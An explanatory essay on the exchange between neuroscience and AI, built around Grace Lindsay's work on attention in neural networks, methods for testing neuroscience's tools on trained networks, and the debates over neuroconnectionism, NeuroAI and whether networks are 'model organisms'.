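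These studies suggest that the most plausible counterpart to self-attention in the brain is a form of memory. This fits Lindsay's judgement, since she described priming as requiring a kind of implicit memory. She also noted, in discussing a different type of network, that retrieving memories by similarity resembles associative memory models in neuroscience. Her claim that self-attention is unlike biological attention still holds, though priming now looks like too narrow a comparison.

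*Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to imitate visual attention that includes both elements she found missing. It combines a pathway that extracts features from an image with another that carries task information back down. At each step, the second pathway produces a map that multiplies the first pathway's activity at the next step. One such network learned seven tasks with handwritten digits, including following a moving digit and searching for a named one.

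The model also reproduced effects that the team had not built in directly. When the task was to follow one of two curves, attention increased the activity of units in the model's first layer, much as it does in V1 neurons in macaques. The effect was larger in the model, with a median modulation index of 0.43, compared with 0.27 in the monkeys. In another task, the model had to detect when a striped patch rotated. It needed a rotation of 8.2 degrees when a cue pointed to the right patch and 10.1 degrees when the cue pointed to the wrong one. Salehi and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something obvious, but needing about two more degrees is a much milder failure.

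Loops and top-down signals are therefore enough to produce many effects of biological attention, at least in small visual tasks. The results don't rule out other mechanisms. The model also doesn't include eye movements, and for some tasks its training used outlines of the correct object, which animals don't receive.

### What AI could still take from biology

Lindsay distinguished two questions about attention: how it improves performance, and how an agent decides where to direct it. Neuroscientists have studied the first at length, but she expected AI to gain more from the second.

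One reason is that many of attention's effects on the brain help mainly because neurons are noisy. For example, attention makes their firing less variable and more synchronised, and standard artificial networks have no equivalent of either. Another reason is that training can find useful changes in activity without guidance from biology. She allowed some exceptions, citing a study in which removing self-attention from a transformer's early layers improved both its results on certain language tasks and its predictions of brain scans.

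Deciding where to direct attention is harder because an agent has to consider its surroundings, its own state and what it needs. Lindsay discussed four influences on this decision:

- **Goals.** An agent with several possible goals must choose which to pursue and which smaller tasks will achieve it.
- **Reward.** Things that once brought a reward keep attracting people's attention after the reward stops. One theory holds that a region at the front of the brain weighs the expected benefit of mental control against its cost.
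- **Curiosity.** New and surprising things attract animals' attention. Programs can imitate this by treating novelty as valuable, although it isn't always clear how to measure novelty.
- **Conflict.** An animal's goal may point to one object while a sudden movement draws it to another. In the visual system, local circuits seem to settle the matter through competition between neurons.

The 2026 gating model does little of this, since the researchers tell it which task to perform. Agents built on language models do more, such as dividing an assigned job into smaller tasks, choosing which file to read next and changing their approach when something fails. Developers achieved this mainly with large amounts of text and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning owes something to animal psychology, but developers did not have to copy the brain's control circuits to use it. People still usually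 choose the overall goal, so these agents face a narrower problem than an animal deciding whether to eat, explore or sleep. Their progress suggests that biology can offer ideas for directing attention but is not a necessary source of them.

### Testing the brain's rule in a network

Lindsay had already investigated the first question, how attention improves performance, with her doctoral supervisor. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) used VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers, which others had trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They replaced its last layer with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, each detecting one category, such as toasters or artichokes.

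They then made the task difficult by laying two photographs transparently over each other in some test images and arranging four photographs in a grid in others. Half of the images contained the target category, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Without attention, the network scored 64.4 per cent on the overlaid images and 55.6 per cent on the grids.

To add attention, they used a rule from neuroscience called the feature similarity gain model. It holds that attention to a feature increases a neuron's activity if the neuron prefers that feature and reduces it if the neuron does not. In the network, the rule becomes:

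output = (1 + *βf*) × normal output

Here *β* is the strength of attention and *f* is the tuning value. To find *f*, the researchers took a filter's average response to the target category, subtracted its average response to all 20 categories, and divided by the standard deviation. If *β* is 0.5, a filter with a tuning value of 0.4 becomes 20 per cent more active, and one with a value of −0.4 becomes 20 per cent less active. The change applies at every position in the image, as feature attention does in the brain.

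Attention helped most when applied at later layers. At the last convolutional layer, it raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid images and 22.8 points on the grids. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used whichever attention strength worked best for each category and layer. In a simpler task with striped patterns, the largest gain was 14.4 points, at layer 10.

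They compared this rule with one based on gradients. They used backpropagation to calculate how each filter's activity would have to change to reduce the classifier's errors, and used that value in place of *f*. Both rules reached the same peak in the last layers, but gradients did significantly better in the middle layers (5 to 8 for overlaid images and 5 to 9 for grids). This supports Lindsay's later argument that training methods can find useful changes in activity without copying the brain.

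The tuning rule did worse in the middle layers because a unit's tuning is a poor guide to its role in classification. Tuning describes what makes a unit respond, but its role depends on how its output affects later layers. For example, a unit might respond to toasters with an activity of 5 and have a connection of −0.2 to the toaster classifier. Raising its activity by 20 per cent, to 6, would lower the toaster score by 0.2, even though the unit is tuned to toasters.

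Lindsay and Miller found real cases like this. The correlation between tuning and gradients was only about 0.2 in early layers and rose to about 0.5 in late ones. Even in the last four convolutional layers, increasing the activity of some filters that strongly preferred a category made the network less likely to choose it. The Transmitter describes a stronger result from Lindsay's team, in which units that fired only for certain objects were unrelated to the network's overall ability to recognise things. The 2018 correlations show a weaker disconnection, since tuning carries some information about a unit's role, but not enough for neuroscientists to infer the role from tuning alone.

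The mismatch also builds up between layers. Boosting the units that prefer toasters in one layer does not necessarily boost those that prefer toasters in the next. Applying attention to every layer at once therefore worked no better than applying it to a single layer.

The model matched results from living brains only in part. It could account for the improvements in several human experiments with activity changes of about 5 per cent, which is plausible. But matching one monkey experiment required a change of roughly 12 per cent, while recordings from the animals' V4 showed only 3.6 per cent. Something besides V4 firing rates probably contributed to the monkeys' improvement.

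Later researchers questioned parts of the approach. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* objects to the yes-or-no classifiers, because the brain presumably keeps its general-purpose visual system and adjusts it to each goal. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* notes that nobody knows whether brains can calculate anything like these gradients. Lindsay and Miller think brains could learn to approximate them, if cells in later areas strengthened their feedback connections to the earlier cells that had made them fire. They find it harder to imagine how later areas would learn to target cells according to their tuning.

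They also proposed an experiment to test which rule the brain follows. An animal would see two striped patterns of different colours and receive a cue to attend to one orientation. In one task it would report whether that orientation was present, and in the other it would report the colour of the pattern with that orientation. If attention follows tuning, it should change the same neurons' activity in the same way in both tasks. If it follows something like gradients, the changes should differ, because the two tasks require different information from the same cells.

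## Her case for a joint science of brains and artificial networks

Lindsay and Miller could find out how poorly tuning predicts a unit's role because they could inspect and change every unit in their network, which nobody can do with a brain. Lindsay has since argued that researchers should use this access to study brains and artificial neural networks in one joint science.

Lindsay made the proposal in March 2023 to about a hundred researchers at an AI workshop at New York University. Other speakers discussed ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what stops working, and probing, which resembles recording from a brain with electrodes. They also drew on psychology, linguistics and the philosophy of mind. Lindsay said all these fields had become so similar in their goals and methods that they could merge into one science, which she called "neural systems understanding". George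 Musser's account of her talk appeared in The Transmitter on 5 June 2024.

She thought neuroscience would benefit most, but she was also critical of it. "The field that I come from, in my opinion, is not delivering," she said, although neuroscience was more than a century old. She had expected that people who built artificial neural systems would be able to turn to neuroscientists. Her criticism is harsh as a judgment of all neuroscience, which has learned a great deal about cells and circuits, but fairer as one of the tools for making sense of a large network, the subject of a paper she had written alone the year before.

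### Trying out neuroscience's methods

In that 2022 paper, Lindsay argued that neuroscientists rarely check whether their analysis methods lead to correct accounts of how a brain works. They check the mathematics and notice when a result looks interesting, but it is easy to find interesting stories in a large set of recordings, and different methods produce different ones. When a story has a gap, researchers can blame brain regions they did not record or a change in the animal's state. They cannot do this with an artificial network, because they can record every unit, cut any connection and repeat the training.

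In her test, a researcher applies a method to a trained network, forms a hypothesis about how the network works, and then alters the network in a way that should have a particular effect if the hypothesis is right. Lindsay grades the outcome on four levels. At the lowest, the method produces nothing anyone can interpret. At the second, it gives some intuition but no clear idea for an experiment. At the third, it suggests an experiment, and at the highest, the experiment confirms the hypothesis.

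Her main example is a network that has learned to recognise handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. The method is demixed principal component analysis, which looks for combinations of units that each carry one kind of information. Suppose one unit's activity is *d* + *n* and another's is *d* − *n*, where *d* depends on the digit and *n* on the noise. Neither unit responds to the digit alone, but half their sum is *d* and half their difference is *n*. If the method finds combinations like these, the researcher can remove the noise component, leaving both units at *d*, and test whether the network recognises digits more accurately. If accuracy doesn't improve, the method has described the activity correctly without explaining how the network recognises digits.

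Lindsay presented this as a proposed experiment with several possible outcomes. DeepMind researchers (2018) had already run this type of test on tuning, deleting units from trained networks and measuring the damage. If strong tuning marks the important units, deleting highly selective units should do the most harm, but these units proved no more important than the rest. Networks that coped well with new data also depended much less on individual units. On Lindsay's scale, tuning reaches only the third level here, because it suggests a clear experiment, but the results don't confirm the hypothesis.

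She cites another study that casts doubt on the pairwise comparison method her team used for its 2021 finding about reinforcement learning. In networks with loops, the method's results depended partly on features unrelated to the network's function, so the 2021 finding needs support from other measures too.

People who develop methods usually test them on data for which they already know the right answer. Lindsay thinks it is an advantage that nobody knows the right answer for a trained network. Researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it, and made-up data tend to contain only the simple mechanisms that researchers already expect. To stop researchers from leaving out failures, she recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and reporting every result.

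Failures in such tests will probably be more informative than successes. If a method cannot explain a network in which every unit is visible, it is unlikely to do better with a partial, noisy recording from a brain. But success on a network might not carry over to brains, which evolved and probably learn by different rules. Lindsay replies that whether these differences matter is an empirical question, which networks trained in more lifelike ways could help answer. She also accepts that standard networks are unsuitable for testing some methods, such as those for studying brain oscillations.

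*Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, a later joint paper, used the name she had proposed. According to the abstract on Northeastern University's page for the paper, applying neuroscience's tools to artificial networks should reveal something about the networks, brains and, "most importantly", the tools themselves. This is a more modest aim than merging several disciplines, because researchers can share tests without sharing a theory.

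Methods can also pass from AI to neuroscience. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which Lindsay co-wrote, compares two ideas that arose separately. One is mixed selectivity, the neuroscientists' term for a single neuron responding to a combination of things. AI researchers use the term superposition when a network represents more features than it has units, so that each unit takes part in several. To separate the features, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity as a longer list of features with only a few active at a time. Lindsay and her co-authors suggest that neuroscientists might benefit from this tool. The joint paper is one of her few statements since 2024 on the exchange between the fields.

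### What an explanation would look like

Even with better tools, neuroscientists would still have to decide what form an explanation of the brain should take. In the 2019 paper, whose first author was Blake Richards, Lindsay and her colleagues proposed explaining brains by the three things engineers specify when they build an artificial network. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve, such as the number of correct answers. The learning rule determines how each connection changes. A researcher can describe all three briefly, whereas a list of the resulting connection strengths may run to millions of numbers.

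Musser describes a study that offers this kind of explanation. Katharina Dobs of Justus Liebig University Giessen wanted to know why some areas of the human visual cortex respond more to faces than to other objects. Her team trained a network with more than 100 million adjustable parameters to identify 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some parts of the network damaged only its recognition of faces, and disabling others damaged only its recognition of objects. Training the network to do both tasks well had been enough to produce this separation, which the team had not built in.

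The network supports the claim that experience is enough to produce face areas. Dobs's team went further and concluded that the brain must acquire them through experience, but babies might also be born with a head start. The team then trained a network to categorise food. They expected no specialised units, because nobody had found a food area in the visual cortex, but the network developed them. Other teams have since found areas for recognising food in the human brain.

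An explanation like this covers why the face area exists but not how it recognises a face. In 2022 Lindsay also wanted a short account of the steps by which a trained network turns inputs into outputs. One of her examples is the idea that the ventral stream "untangles" images. Measured pixel by pixel, a photograph of a dog may be closer to a photograph of a cat than to one of the same dog in another pose, so no simple rule can sort the two animals. Successive stages of the ventral stream rearrange the neural activity until a simple rule can separate them. Researchers can use this account to predict experimental results even though it contains no equations.

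Lindsay's hope for compact accounts conflicts with the 2019 proposal only if one takes the proposal to mean that neuroscientists should stop looking for them. She said she would change her mind if extensive work on artificial networks showed that simple accounts are mostly out of reach. In her view, neuroscientists should then treat that finding as relevant to what they can hope to achieve with brains.

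### Prediction and explanation

Lindsay and ten co-authors make a broader defence of artificial networks as brain models in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core of assumptions, which its members protect, and a belt of hypotheses, which they test and replace. For example, when the planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet.

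The reasoning is that a theory *T* makes a prediction *O* only with the help of other assumptions *A*:

if *T* and *A*, then *O*

If *O* is false, either *T* or *A* may be wrong. Lakatos therefore judged a programme by its record over time. A progressive programme keeps producing new insights and predictions, some of which prove correct, while a degenerating one produces no new predictions and repeatedly fails to account for the evidence.

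The neuroconnectionist core is that brain science needs complex models made of many interacting parts, and that artificial networks are a suitable language for expressing them. The belt contains more specific claims, such as that a network whose signals travel only forwards can account for object recognition. This claim failed because such networks could not reproduce how neural activity changes over time, and researchers improved the match by adding loops. Others had objected that networks needed millions of labelled pictures, which children never get, but researchers then found that networks trained without labels matched brain data about as well. Doerig and colleagues call shortcomings like these signposts, not roadblocks, and judge the programme "highly progressive".

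*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers and colleagues, 2023) challenged the evidence that these networks are the best models of human vision. Much of that evidence comes from scoring how well a network predicts people's errors or brain activity on a fixed set of images. A high score doesn't show which property of the network produced it. If every boat in the set is on water, a network that detects the texture of water may predict the activity of neurons that respond to the shape of boats. An experimenter could test for this by showing boats on grass. In their response to critics, Bowers and colleagues argued that researchers should develop models to explain rather than to predict.

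*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger with a deliberately absurd model. The team connected a map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. The team points out that the model explained nothing about either animal, because the trained network could make up for the mismatch between the worm's nervous system and the fly's body.

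A similar problem can arise when researchers fit weighted sums of a network's units to real neurons' responses. Doerig and colleagues themselves warn that such flexible fitting can hide large differences between rival models. For the same reason, the realistic gait of the simulated rat from Lindsay's lab is weaker evidence than the effect of deleting particular cell types.

*Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Bowers that Lindsay signed, describes these networks as a language in which researchers can state many different hypotheses about computation. On this view, a network's failure on a test is evidence against one hypothesis, not against the whole approach.

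The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and his co-authors write that everyone, themselves included, expects deep networks to play an important role in modelling human vision. They still disagree with their critics about what models are for, how to judge a match with human vision, the value of other kinds of model, and the effect of hype. Doerig and colleagues accept that fitting data is not enough for understanding. They see little value in reporting how much of the brain's activity a single network predicts, because even a random network predicts some of it. They recommend comparing networks that differ in one respect, such as whether they have loops, but share the same training images, objective and learning rule. If only the network with loops reproduces the timing of neural responses, researchers learn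 something about what loops do.

This is a good answer to the charge that the failures of present networks discredit the approach, but it is less convincing on whether the approach could ever fail. A language cannot be false, and a large enough artificial network can in principle imitate almost any system, so researchers will always be able to build one that fits the latest finding. They can, however, make predictions before the data arrive. Several of the improvements that Doerig and colleagues list do not pass this test, because they repaired known faults. For example, anatomists knew that the visual system has loops long before anyone added them to these models. Dobs's food result is better evidence, since the network came first.

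The people who judge the programme to be progressive also work in it. Guest and Martin (2025) are less impressed. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, they used formal logic to compare research on artificial networks before and after about 2010, and concluded that their field often fails to follow important arguments through to their conclusions.

### Brain research as a route to better AI

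The neuroconnectionists want to use artificial networks to explain brains. Also in 2023, Anthony Zador and a large group of co-authors, not including Lindsay, argued that brain research could improve AI. *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* called for investment in basic research that joins the two fields. It also proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must handle the physical world as skilfully as the real one. Zador and his co-authors wanted to shift attention from language and games to abilities that all animals share, which evolved over more than 500 million years.

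Fellous and colleagues renewed the case in 2026, after a workshop the previous August. They advocate AI that draws on neuroscience. They think it could make algorithms more efficient, widen their scope, and change how people understand the brain.

The two programmes measure success differently. An artificial squirrel that leaps between branches as well as a real one would pass Zador's test however it worked inside. A neuroconnectionist would also require its internal activity to match recordings from real squirrels. In vision, better performance already no longer guarantees a closer match to neural recordings, as Lindsay warned in 2020 might happen, and Doerig and colleagues report the same pattern in newer engineering designs.

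The programmes are still compatible, and Blake Richards and Konrad Kording co-wrote both papers. A convincing artificial animal would give neuroscientists a new model to test, and a good model of an animal's movement might help someone build a robot, as the two locomotion projects in Lindsay's lab suggest. Lindsay and Zador disagree mainly about how much AI needs neuroscience. Language models have improved enormously since 2023 with little new input from neuroscience, which fits Lindsay's view better than Zador's. But Zador's group chose physical skill as its test, and progress with language does not settle whether AI needs neuroscience for that.

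The connection between neuroscience and AI seems to be growing, though it still needs widening, according to a citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). Citations show that researchers in each field are reading the other's work, but they are a poor measure of how much either field has gained.

### Are artificial networks model organisms?

Some researchers who experiment on artificial networks have begun to call them model organisms, a term for species such as mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other species. Marc Coutanche, a psychologist at Rice University, objects to this in *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems*, an essay published in The Transmitter on 13 November 2026. He considers networks powerful tools for studying the mind and brain, but he worries that the label could distort funding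 priorities and that using it ignores how much a shared evolutionary history explains.

Shared ancestry gives biologists a reason to expect that a finding in one species will carry over to another. Mice and people, for example, inherited many of the same genes and types of brain cell from a common ancestor. Researchers can't rely on shared ancestry when they compare a brain with an artificial network, so they have to establish each resemblance separately.

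This objection does not undermine Lindsay's proposal for testing methods, which requires only that a network's activity meet the assumptions of the method. The objection has more force against neuroconnectionism, which uses networks to draw conclusions about brains, although Doerig and colleagues ask researchers to check how well the two match at several levels. The worry about funding is also reasonable, because funders who came to see networks as a replacement for animals might stop paying for the recordings that researchers need to find out whether a network resembles a brain.

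Shared ancestry helps much less with language, though. As Musser points out in The Transmitter, researchers can map a cat's visual cortex in detail, but cats have no language areas to map. A language model is a very imperfect substitute for a human brain, but researchers can examine its parts while it produces sentences, which they can't do with any laboratory animal.
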